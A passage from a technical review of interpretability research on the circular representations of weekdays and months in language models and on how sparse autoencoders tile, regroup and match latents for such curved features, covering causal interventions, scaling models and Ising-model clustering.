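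The weekday scores are less clear-cut than the picture. The 2025 version by Engels and colleagues reports a separability index of 0.95 bits in the plane that shows the circle, well above the half-bit guideline, and a mixture index of 47.5%. A perfect circle would have a mixture index of about 22%, and seven equally common spots at the corners of a heptagon would have one of 29%, because a line can pass through two of them. Faint mentions of any day, which lie near the tip of the cone, may account for part of the difference. The case for irreducibility therefore rests on comparison with other clusters, most of which scored worse on both indices.

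Feucht points out that the third step of the method also selects the data. It discards activations where no weekday latent is active, so mostly weekday words remain, and the main differences among those will be differences between days. This could explain why the days separate, but not why they fall in order. Mendel considers the order the real discovery, because superposition alone doesn't explain why Tuesday's direction lies between Monday's and Wednesday's.

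Bloom applied PCA directly to the decoder directions of the GPT-2 weekday latents and could recover the correct order of the days, but it was much less obvious than in the rebuilt activations. Many of these latents responded to several days with different strengths, so the circle comes partly from how they combine. Even so, when Engels and colleagues grouped latents by how often they were active together, they found no interesting clusters.

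All five circles the search found concern the calendar. To explain why it found nothing else, Engels and colleagues suggest that they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, that most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, that the clustering may be too weak, or that such features may be rare. Mendel adds the streetlight effect: researchers were primed to notice circles because they already knew them from small networks trained on modular addition. Plotting two components at a time also favors shapes recognizable in two dimensions. If a curve bends through many dimensions, its latents can point in nearly perpendicular directions, so a similarity threshold would separate them.

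### Changing the day inside the model

To test whether the circles in the activations play a part in the model's behavior, Engels and colleagues used questions that require counting around a cycle, such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". They wrote 49 prompts about days, combining seven starting days with durations of one to seven days, and 144 corresponding prompts about months.

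| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 performed at about the level of chance, so a model can have the circles without being able to do this arithmetic. In 17 of its 19 mistakes on months, Mistral gave the month just before the correct one. The two larger models failed when the same problems were written as explicit modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

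The intervention changed the starting day inside the model while leaving the prompt alone. The researchers collected the activations at the word for the starting day and kept their top five principal components. If $W$ is the matrix that extracts these components, they fitted a linear map $P$ that sends each activation to the right place on a unit circle. For day number $\alpha$, this place is

$$\mathrm{circle}(\alpha) = \big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big).$$

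To substitute another day $\alpha'$, they replaced the activation with

$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^\top P^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(\alpha') - PW\bar{x}\big),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over all prompts and $P^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $P$, which maps the circle back into the space of the five components. The new activation has the coordinates of the substitute day on the circle and is average in every other respect. This removes any other trace of the original day, which the model might otherwise have used as a backup.

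They measured success by the difference between two logits, the scores from which the model computes its next-word probabilities. The difference is the logit of the original answer minus that of the answer for the substitute day, so a negative value means that the model now prefers the new answer. They averaged it over 294 substitutions for days and 1,584 for months, and compared the intervention with three baselines:

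- replacing the whole layer at that word with the activation from a prompt containing the other day,
- replacing only the top five principal components,
- replacing the whole layer with the average activation, which contains no information about the day.

In the early layers of both models, changing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole layer, especially for days. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the end of the prompt. Changing the circle also usually worked better than changing the top five components, even though the circle lies within them. This comparison is not quite fair, because the five-component baseline left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other traces of the original day.

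In another test on layer 5 of Mistral, the researchers moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, up to twice its radius from the center. The day the model output depended mainly on the point's angle.

In these main experiments, Engels and colleagues used a probe to find the circle in activations from the task prompts, with the correct days as labels. They did not use the circles from the clustering. In one case they connected the two by projecting Mistral's activations onto the plane of the weekday cluster from layer 8, where they also found a circle, and repeating the intervention within that plane. The average logit difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe at the same layer, which gives odds of roughly 7 to 1 and 13 to 1 in favor of the new answer.

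The plane from the clustering also transferred better to other layers. When the researchers used the layer 8 probes on layer 6, the ordinary probe had no effect (0.03), while the cluster-based probe gave −2.32. This suggests the SAE had found something more stable than a fit to one layer's task data. But the test covered only days, in one model and at five neighboring layers. There is no direct evidence for months, or for anything in Llama, that a cluster of SAE latents identifies the subspace the model uses.

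### Whether the model calculates on the circle

Engels and colleagues call the circles the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, but their interventions support only the weaker claim that later layers read the day mentioned in the prompt from the circle. Changing the position on the circle would affect the answer whether the model computes by rotating around the circle or by converting the day to a number and adding.

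In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the second kind of procedure in Llama-3.1-8B. As before, they could recover the circle at the word for the starting day or month. At the end of the prompt, where the model combines the start with the duration, the answer appeared by layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle for it until layers 22 to 25. The model first computes an ordinary sum. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February.

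The researchers tested this by copying part of the layer 18 activation from a question about months into a plain addition problem. In more than 60% of cases, the model output the sum from the months question, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never output a month. Most of this addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. The model also uses these neurons for weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. They track the sum in cycles with lengths such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, instead of 7 or 12.

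The model's errors are also hard to explain by rotation, because the step from December to January would be no harder than any other. Llama-3.1-8B answered all of the months questions correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 68% of them when it was between 13 and 24.

The evidence for days is less clear. Feucht and colleagues had to assume that Monday counts as 5 in one experiment and Saturday as 0 in another to make sense of their weekday results, and they say they do not understand the numbering. They also studied a different version of Llama and did not study Mistral. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues had found a clear circle for the answer at layer 25, after subtracting what the starting day and duration could explain, and suggested that the model might be using trigonometry. But a circle that late could also come from converting a finished sum back into a day.

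### Seven days or a continuous week

If the circle represents time continuously, points between Monday and Tuesday should also have a meaning. Engels and colleagues did not measure how far "very early" and "very late" moved a weekday toward its neighbors in Mistral, or test whether the model used the shift.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, whether clock time shifts a day's position on the circle. In sentences giving a day and one of 22 clock times, the time moved the day in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model mostly represented the hour along a separate direction, almost perpendicular to the plane of the circle.

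They then moved the activation halfway to the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also took the direction that separates late from early and removed its component along the circle. A change of the same size along the resulting direction moved the prediction by one to two hours.

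Gupta and colleagues also looked for other uses of the arcs. When a sentence was undecided between two days, its activation moved toward the center along the line for one of them rather than around the circle. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the surrounding text shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this common shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters. When they steered an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Mistral and GPT-2 XL showed the same pattern, though much more weakly in GPT-2 XL.

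The researchers are cautious about this last result because low sensitivity may not mark the states a model uses, and the scores for the weekday names themselves contribute to the pattern. They also examined only one concept, days of the week, which is already discrete. They did not test words such as "weekend", which Engels and colleagues had found between two days in Mistral.

Still, their measurements remove most of the evidence for a continuous representation of the week, which also affects how the definition of an irreducible feature applies. Seven exact points in a plane are strictly a mixture, because a line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the data and misses the rest. The weekday circle can therefore count as irreducible only as a matter of degree, even though it is the standard example of a multidimensional feature.

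## How curved features use up a sparse autoencoder's latents

Suppose the activations for one feature lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE may use only one latent for each point. The best reconstruction of a point is then its projection onto the nearest decoder direction. With $N$ evenly spaced directions, no point is more than $\pi/N$ radians from one of them, so the worst error is $\sin(\pi/N)$.

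| Latents | Worst error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

Two signed coordinates would reconstruct the whole circle exactly. Since SAE activities cannot be negative, this could be done with four latents, one for each end of each axis, with at most two active at a time. Covering the circle with single latents never reconstructs it exactly, however many there are. The number of latents needed rises steeply with dimension. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a general lower bound on this number for features with more dimensions than the SAE has active latents to describe them.

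Real SAEs can use more than one latent per feature, but the L1 penalty still favors tiling because it is lowest when a latent points in the same direction as the data point. Adding latents around the circle therefore lowers the loss, even though four latents are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly.

### Dividing a fixed number of latents among features

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, so any used to represent a circular feature are unavailable for other features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ask when this becomes a serious problem. They adapt a model from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) of how a neural network should divide its capacity among data clusters of very different sizes. They replace capacity with latents and clusters with features.

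They assume that every latent responds to only one feature, that its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. The reconstruction errors for different features then add up by Pythagoras's theorem, and so do the sparsity penalties. If feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and has $n_i$ latents, the average loss is

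$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the lowest loss on feature $i$ that $n_i$ latents can achieve. Training an SAE is now a matter of choosing the $n_i$. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption and overlapping features violate these assumptions.

In the simplest case, every feature is either fully present or absent. One latent reconstructs it perfectly and a second adds nothing, so the best use of $N$ latents is to give one to each of the $N$ most common features. A larger SAE simply finds more features, in order of frequency. If frequency falls with rank as

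$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)},$$

the loss that additional latents can still remove shrinks as $N^{-\alpha}$. Researchers do observe power laws of this kind when they train SAEs of increasing size.

A manifold differs because a second, tenth or hundredth latent may still help a little. Michaud and colleagues represent this with a second power law, $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$, which for simplicity they apply to every feature. At the best allocation, moving one latent from any feature to any other brings no gain, so $p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ must be the same for all features that have latents. Therefore

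$$n_i = \kappa\, i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta},$$

where the constant $\kappa$ depends on $N$. The list of features with latents ends at the rank $D$ where $n_i$ falls to about 1, so $D = \kappa^{1/\gamma}$. What happens as $N$ grows depends on whether the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ keeps growing or converges.

If $\alpha < \beta$, then $\gamma$ is less than 1 and the sum keeps growing. Working it out gives

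$$D \approx \frac{\beta-\alpha}{1+\beta}\, N ,$$

so a constant share of new latents goes to new features. The loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, just as it did without manifolds.

If $\beta < \alpha$, the sum converges, $\kappa$ is proportional to $N$, and

$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

In this harmful regime, the exponent is below 1, so the number of features found per latent tends to zero as the SAE grows. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. The loss falls only as $N^{-\beta}$, and nearly all of the improvement comes from finer tiling of the most common manifolds.

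A feature receives more latents when $\beta$ is low, even though each latent then helps it less, because there is always some loss left to remove. If the feature is very common, even a tiny improvement on it can outweigh the benefit of learning a rare feature. When $\beta$ is high, a few latents remove nearly all of the loss on a feature, so the next latent is more useful elsewhere.

A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents when $\beta$ is much smaller than $\alpha$. Michaud and colleagues simulated this with $\alpha = 0.5$, making the most common feature a manifold and all the others simple. An SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. The same balancing argument gives this figure if $\beta = 0.05$. With $\beta = 2$, the rate at which mean squared error falls in the circle example, the manifold takes only about 13,000 of the 100 million latents. The flat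 circle, the standard example of tiling, is therefore a poor example of this problem.

### Experiments on circles and spheres

To estimate $\beta$, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on one artificial manifold at a time. On a circle, the latents of ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty spread around the circumference, each active on its own arc. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. On higher-dimensional spheres, it was still falling at 10,000 latents. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, the slope between 100 and 10,000 latents corresponded to a $\beta$ of about 0.05.

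That number probably exaggerates the problem. The penalty weight was 0.1, so even a latent that points exactly at a data point leaves a loss of about 0.0975, most of which is the penalty for being active. Adding latents cannot remove this floor. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that fitting a pure power law to a curve with a floor underestimates how fast the rest of the loss falls, and only the rest matters for the allocation. Simple geometry suggests a steeper decline. On a surface with $m$ intrinsic dimensions, the spacing between $n$ latents shrinks as $n^{-1/m}$ and the squared error as $n^{-2/m}$, which gives a $\beta$ of 0.25 to 0.33 when $m$ is between 6 and 8. A $\beta$ in that range would still be harmful if $\alpha$ is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.3$, the manifold in the simulation would take about 84 million latents instead of 97 million.

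When Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with points at varying distances from the center, using radii between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped falling at about $2d$ latents for a feature in $d$ dimensions. The SAEs had apparently learned two latents for each axis, one for the positive direction and one for the negative. With JumpReLU, an activation function that sets activities below a learned threshold to zero without shrinking the others, the loss again declined gradually on hollow spheres and leveled off near $2d$ latents when the radius varied.

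A likely explanation is that a latent in these SAEs switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, which selects everything on one side of a straight line. On a circle of fixed radius, this can pick out a short arc. A threshold of 0.92 makes a latent active on an arc of 45 degrees when the radius is 1. The same latent is never active at radius 0.5 and is active on an arc of 125 degrees at radius 2, so it can't mark out a narrow range of angles at every intensity.

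This explanation would not apply to TopK, which selects latents by comparing them with one another. Ignoring any offsets, doubling an activation doubles all of the weighted sums, so the same latents remain the largest. Bhalla and colleagues observed a corresponding difference in Llama 3.1 8B, where TopK latents divided the space around the weekdays by angle and L1 latents divided it along straight lines. Michaud and colleagues did not test TopK on their spheres, so the reassuring result may not extend to it.

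Dalili and Mahdavi tested TopK on artificial data in which each activation was the sum of four features chosen from 256. For each feature, they counted the latents responsible for 90% of the reconstruction within its subspace.

| Active latents per input | 4-dimensional feature | 16-dimensional feature |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8.1 latents | 31.8 latents |
| 32 | 8.0 latents | 646.8 latents |

With 64 active latents, the SAE used about two latents per dimension, as in the experiments with varying radius. With 32, an average of only eight were available for each feature present, too few to describe 16 dimensions. The latent count for the largest features rose to 646.8, and the SAE explained only 47% of their variance, down from 93%. Some of those latents may belong mainly to other features whose directions overlap the subspace. Even so, the sparsity limit seems to matter at least as much as the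 feature's shape.

### Whether real SAEs waste latents on manifolds

Whether real networks fall in the harmful regime depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and neither value is known. Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate $\alpha$ using Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They ranked the latents by how often each was active and measured how steeply the frequency fell between the 100th and the 10,000th. The slope was −0.74 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with about 32,000. They write that these slopes would imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 if latents matched features one to one.

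That does not follow from their own formula, in which the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$. These slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, which is on the harmless side of the threshold for any $\beta$, at least over that range of ranks. However, latent frequencies are weak evidence either way, because tiling divides one common feature's occurrences among many less active latents, which would itself flatten the curve. For a second guess, which they call highly speculative, the researchers use exponents of 0.07 to 0.34 from language model scaling laws.

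They also looked for tiling directly. If many latents cover one low-dimensional manifold, each should have a neighbor with almost the same decoder direction. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, latents were closer to their nearest neighbors than random directions would be, but few were extremely close. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor. The researchers examined one of these SAEs, with about 262,000 latents, and found that the neighbor never activated on a sample of more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile some manifold there and the surplus latents then died during training.

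An SAE for Inception-v1, an image classifier, had a substantial fraction of latents with near-identical neighbors. These latents could simply be duplicates, because an L1 penalty is the same whether one latent is active or two copies split the same activation.

The neighbor test works well for circles, where 32 evenly spaced latents have a cosine similarity of 0.98 to their neighbors, but it is much less sensitive in higher dimensions. A thousand random directions in eight dimensions are typically almost 30 degrees from their nearest neighbors, a similarity of about 0.88. An SAE could therefore use a thousand latents on such a feature without producing the pairs that Michaud and colleagues looked for, and their model predicts the most waste on these features.

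Michaud and colleagues say they do not resolve whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime, and they describe their paper as mainly a way of framing the question. They consider the experiments with varying radius the strongest argument against the danger, because real features, such as the weekday cone in GPT-2, vary in intensity. They do not know what happens if a manifold also bends through many extra dimensions.

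Later work shows that real SAEs use more latents per manifold than they need, but it doesn't show that they use thousands. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of several known manifolds, they added latents to the reconstruction one at a time, starting with the most useful. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold spans, a pattern they call dilution. They did not measure whether dilution causes SAEs to miss rarer features.

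Dalili and Mahdavi grouped similar decoder directions in published SAEs and compared the number of latents in each group with the number of dimensions needed to explain 80% of the group's variance. The median ratio of latents to dimensions was 1.67 for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2, close to the two latents per dimension in the experiments with varying radius. But these medians are weak evidence against the harmful regime, because in that regime a few very common manifolds would absorb most of the latents while typical groups stayed small.

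Some redundancy has causes other than manifolds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Some latents added information that the smaller SAE lacked, while others described what it already represented in finer detail. Part of a large SAE's extra capacity therefore goes to features that the smaller one already represents. Some of these latents were combinations, such as a single latent for "blue square" in place of one for "blue" and one for "square". Sparsity encourages such combinations even when every feature is one-dimensional.

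The broadest evidence comes from Zaher and colleagues, who analyzed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Wider dictionaries reduced the error more slowly in layers whose activations were more curved and had higher intrinsic dimension. In the larger model, a measure of curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how fast the error fell. On 150 artificial manifolds, where the two properties varied independently, intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size.

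This supports the assumption that geometry affects $\beta$. It does not show how the latents are divided among features, because Zaher and colleagues measured the error for whole layers, not the number of latents per feature. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, the total loss falls at a rate set by the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A slow decline could therefore mean that SAEs are tiling common manifolds, or just that the network has many rare features that the SAEs have not yet learned.

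## Regrouping split latents by which ones fire together

When an SAE spreads a manifold over many latents, their combined activity still contains the manifold's geometry, so it may be possible to regroup the latents after training. Engels and colleagues did this for days of the week and months of the year by clustering latents with similar decoder directions. In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues argued that decoder directions are often the wrong basis for grouping, and that researchers should look at which latents are active together and which never are.

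### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed set of latents reconstructs every point on it. Suppose the manifold $\mathcal{M}$ spans $k$ dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues define capture with precision $\varepsilon$ as the existence of a set $S$ of at most $k$ latents for which

$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{M}.$$

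The set has to be the same everywhere on the manifold. Only the activities change from point to point, and they serve as coordinates.

The alternative is tiling, which takes two forms. In shattering, different regions of the manifold activate almost entirely different latents. In dilution, the active sets overlap heavily, but no set of $k$ latents accounts for the whole manifold. For example, if 12 latents cover a circle and each is active on its own arc of 30 degrees, the circle is shattered. If each is active on an arc of 120 degrees, four latents are active at any point and the circle is diluted. Reconstruction error can be low in all of these cases, so it does not distinguish them.

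### A guarantee for an idealized decoder

Bhalla and colleagues also prove a theorem about when capture is possible. Suppose a manifold lies in a flat $k$-dimensional subspace, and $k$ of the SAE's decoder directions span exactly that subspace. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. If

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

and the SAE reconstructs the manifold with an error of at most $\lambda$, then an idealized sparse decoder using the same dictionary captures the manifold with an error proportional to $\lambda$. The condition on $\mu$, called incoherence, ensures that no outside direction can pass for a combination of the right ones. It becomes stricter as $k$ grows: the limit is 0.33 for two dimensions, 0.2 for three and about 0.05 for ten.

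The idealized decoder is orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts the best fit, and repeats this on what is left. After each choice it recalculates the activities of all the directions chosen so far. The encoder of a trained SAE computes every activity in a single pass and cannot revise them, so it may switch on the wrong latents even when the dictionary is suitable. The theorem therefore describes what a dictionary makes possible, which a trained SAE may not achieve. It also assumes that $k$ suitable directions exist, which training does not guarantee.

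Real SAEs are unlikely to satisfy the incoherence condition. It applies to every pair of directions in the dictionary, so a single pair of near-duplicates violates it. Michaud and colleagues found such pairs in SAEs for Gemma. The proof also allows negative coefficients, while SAE activations are non-negative. An SAE therefore needs at least three directions to represent a flat circle, and at least two of them will have an absolute similarity of 0.5 or more, which is above the limit of 0.33.

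### A benchmark with known manifolds

To see what trained SAEs do, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. The manifolds were six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. The researchers rescaled them to the same average size and placed each in a random subspace. Every test point was the sum of points on four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents per input.

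Each manifold gets its own capture score. The procedure selects decoder directions one at a time, each time choosing the one that explains the most remaining variance. It then switches off all the other latents and measures how much of the manifold's true contribution remains. A score near 1 with only $k$ latents means the SAE has captured the manifold.

The number of active latents allowed, or budget, determined the outcome:

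- With the smallest budgets, unrelated manifolds shared latents and each manifold was shattered.
- The capture score peaked at a budget of about 4, where fairly compact sets of latents covered each manifold.
- With large budgets, many redundant latents were active at each point, and the manifolds were diluted.

The peak cannot reflect capture in the strict sense. With four manifolds present, a budget of 4 active latents allows an average of one per manifold, but the manifolds span an average of 2.6 dimensions. Giving every manifold one latent per dimension would take ten or eleven active latents.

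The benchmark is also probably less crowded than a language model. Its 48 manifolds span 126 dimensions in total, so they could just fit into 128 dimensions without overlapping. Their random subspaces overlap anyway, but the data fall just short of Bhalla and colleagues' own criterion for superposition.

### Grouping latents with an Ising model

Counting how often two latents are active together is a poor way to find groups, because a latent that is active on most inputs is often active alongside any other latent, and two latents may coincide only because both depend on a third. Bhalla and colleagues address both problems with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Schneidman and colleagues applied it to biological neurons in 2006 and found that interactions between pairs accounted for most of the correlations in a group of neurons.

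The method has four steps:

1. Replace each latent's activity with an on-off variable $s_i$, which is $+1$ if the latent is active and $-1$ if it is not.
2. Fit the model
$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big).$$
3. Group latents that have strong couplings $J_{ij}$, whether positive or negative, using the Louvain algorithm, which looks for densely linked communities in a network.
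4. Apply PCA to the activities of each group, and check that a few components explain much more variance than the rest.

The second sum counts every pair twice, hence the factor of one half. The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how latents $i$ and $j$ depend on each other once all the other latents are known, and it is zero if they are then independent. Computing the probabilities exactly would mean summing over every combination of on and off states, so the researchers instead fit the model by predicting each latent from the others:

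$$P(s_i = 1 \mid \text{the rest}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-2(h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij} s_j)\big)}.$$

A penalty sets weak couplings to zero.

Negative couplings matter because latents that tile a manifold can exclude one another. Imagine a circle that four latents, North, East, South and West, divide into quarters. The circle is present in 2,000 of 10,000 inputs, so each latent is active on 500. North and East are active together only once, at their shared boundary. Two unrelated latents that are each active on 500 inputs would coincide about 25 times by chance. For a pair considered alone, the coupling is a quarter of the logarithm of

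$$\frac{n_{\text{both}}\; n_{\text{neither}}}{n_{\text{first only}}\; n_{\text{second only}}},$$

where each $n$ is a number of inputs.

| Pair of latents | Inputs with both active | Correlation | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually active together | 400 | 0.79 | 1.48 |
| Unrelated | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| North and East | 1 | −0.05 | −0.83 |

North and East have perpendicular decoder directions and almost no correlation, so a method that links latents with similar decoder directions or high correlation would not link them. Their coupling is strongly negative, so a method that groups latents by the absolute value of their coupling puts them together.

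Once a group is known, the signs of its couplings indicate how the SAE represents the manifold. Captured manifolds should have mostly positive couplings, because the same latents are active at every point. Shattered manifolds should have mostly negative couplings, and diluted ones a mixture. Dilution is the hardest case for the method because mixed signs do not produce clear communities, so Bhalla and colleagues add the PCA check. On the benchmark, the couplings matched the true manifolds best at budgets of roughly 8 to 16, which includes the ten or eleven latents needed for full capture.

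Two latents can be strongly coupled without belonging to one manifold. Latents for French and German, for example, are mutually exclusive, but under the definition by Engels and colleagues, languages are a mixture and not an irreducible feature. The PCA check helps distinguish the two cases, because ten languages that each have their own direction span ten dimensions, while ten tiles of a flat circle span two. The check is less useful if the manifold itself bends through many dimensions. A positive coupling can also mean that two separate concepts often occur together in text.

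Exclusion is also hard to detect between rare latents. In an SAE with 32,768 latents, 64 of which are active on each token, the average latent is active on 0.2% of tokens. Two unrelated latents this rare would fire together on about four tokens in a million, so never seeing them together is weak evidence of exclusion unless the sample contains several million tokens.

### Comparing five similarity measures

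Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with four simpler measures on latents from Llama 3.1 8B:

- cosine similarity between decoder directions,
- the probability that one latent is active given that another is,
- correlation between the strengths of their activities,
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents coincide with how often they would by chance.

One test used the top three latents from each of three known manifolds (colors, days and temperature). The aim was to see whether each measure gave high values for pairs of latents from the same manifold and low values for pairs from different manifolds. Ising couplings and conditional probability separated the three groups most clearly. Decoder similarity and correlation failed to separate them.

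The test is small. Nine latents make only 36 pairs, and in only nine of those do both latents belong to the same manifold. The researchers also compared the results visually without computing a score. Conditional probability did about as well as the Ising model and is much easier to compute, so the test does not show that the Ising model is needed. The Ising model's main theoretical advantage is in grouping latents that exclude one another, but conditional probability could not have done well if these nine had mostly excluded one another.

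The choice of latents may also have put decoder similarity at a disadvantage. The team picked each latent for the variance that earlier ones left unexplained, which favors directions unlike those already chosen. Decoder similarity did find the days of the week in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, although the researchers also chose which clusters to inspect in those searches. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tested 16 configurations of a graph-based version, and none divided the space in a way that met the study's requirements. Subspaces built from clusters of SAE directions still did better than the study's other baselines.

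### What the method found in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then applied the whole procedure to a BatchTopK SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, without specifying which manifolds to look for. It produced separate groups for temperature, colors and political bias, all of which the team already knew from labeled data. In Goodfire's account of the work, a temperature latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the manifold, and a latent for extreme heat is active at the other.

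The procedure also found a manifold that the team had not known about. It encodes the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text, which the researchers call epistemic uncertainty. The method can therefore suggest new hypotheses, but its reliability is hard to judge. The team reports recovering three of the nine manifolds for which it had labeled data, and it gives no rate of false discoveries. Moving activations along several known manifolds, including temperature and colors, smoothly changed the language model's output. However, those experiments used positions computed from labeled examples, not the groups from the Ising model, so they do not test whether the language model uses the new manifold.

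Bhalla and colleagues warn that grouping latents after training is unreliable, mainly because of mixed selectivity, where one latent responds to several different things. On the manifold for years, for instance, most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 therefore fires together with the latents for many decades and does not mark any one region of the timeline. Bhalla and colleagues call the method "a workaround, not a solution" until dictionaries can learn geometric objects directly. Goodfire, where much of the team works, says it is developing new architectures for this purpose.

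### Matching latents across dictionaries

If many different tilings can cover the same manifold, two SAEs trained on the same data could have different latents and still represent the same geometry. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why SAE latents often change from one training run to another. When they compared their own SAEs, the decoder directions matched poorly. The latents' activities matched well on points from a known manifold, but not on random text.

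In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with 96 SAEs for GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable latents still lay in a similar part of activation space in every run. A classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one SAE worked nearly as well on another.

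This supports the idea that SAEs can divide the same region in different ways, but it does not show that the region consists of concept manifolds. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, far more than any known manifold, and many of them responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them also affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents did.

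Matching latents one to one cannot work when two dictionaries split a feature differently. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) allows partial matches by using optimal transport, a method for moving material from one set of places to another while minimizing the total distance it travels. Here the material is each latent's share of its dictionary's total energy, where energy means average squared activity. Two latents are close if they are active on the same inputs in similar proportions.

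Suppose one SAE has a single latent for a feature, and another splits it into two latents that share its direction and account for 60% and 40% of its energy. The plan then assigns 60% of the single latent's energy to one part and 40% to the other. In a simple model of absorption, the plan assigns the absorbing latent the same share of the general latent's energy that it has absorbed. Suvorikova and colleagues prove these results for isolated groups of latents, but in a full dictionary, other latents compete for the same matches.

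They also prove that decoder similarity and similarity of activity can give opposite results, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly. Two latents with identical directions may never be active together, and two with perpendicular directions may always be active in the same proportion. Neither measure can therefore substitute for the other, regardless of the result on nine latents from Llama.

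Partial matches did occur in experiments on four small language models. In TinyStories-1M, two latents from different SAEs both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan assigned 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's total, so the second was also matched with other latents. Weak latents accounted for a disproportionate share of the differences between SAEs. In the three larger models, they held about 10% of the total energy but accounted for 28% to 40% of the measured discrepancy.

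The researchers tested their 95% confidence intervals on artificial data. The intervals contained the true value 94.5% to 95.5% of the time, but were much less reliable when a few rare documents had a large influence. The researchers caution that a high matched fraction does not establish that two latents have the same meaning or effect on the model. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) takes meaning into account more directly. Its materials include a prompt for using a language model to group latents by the text that activates them and the words they promote.

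### Clusters in applied work

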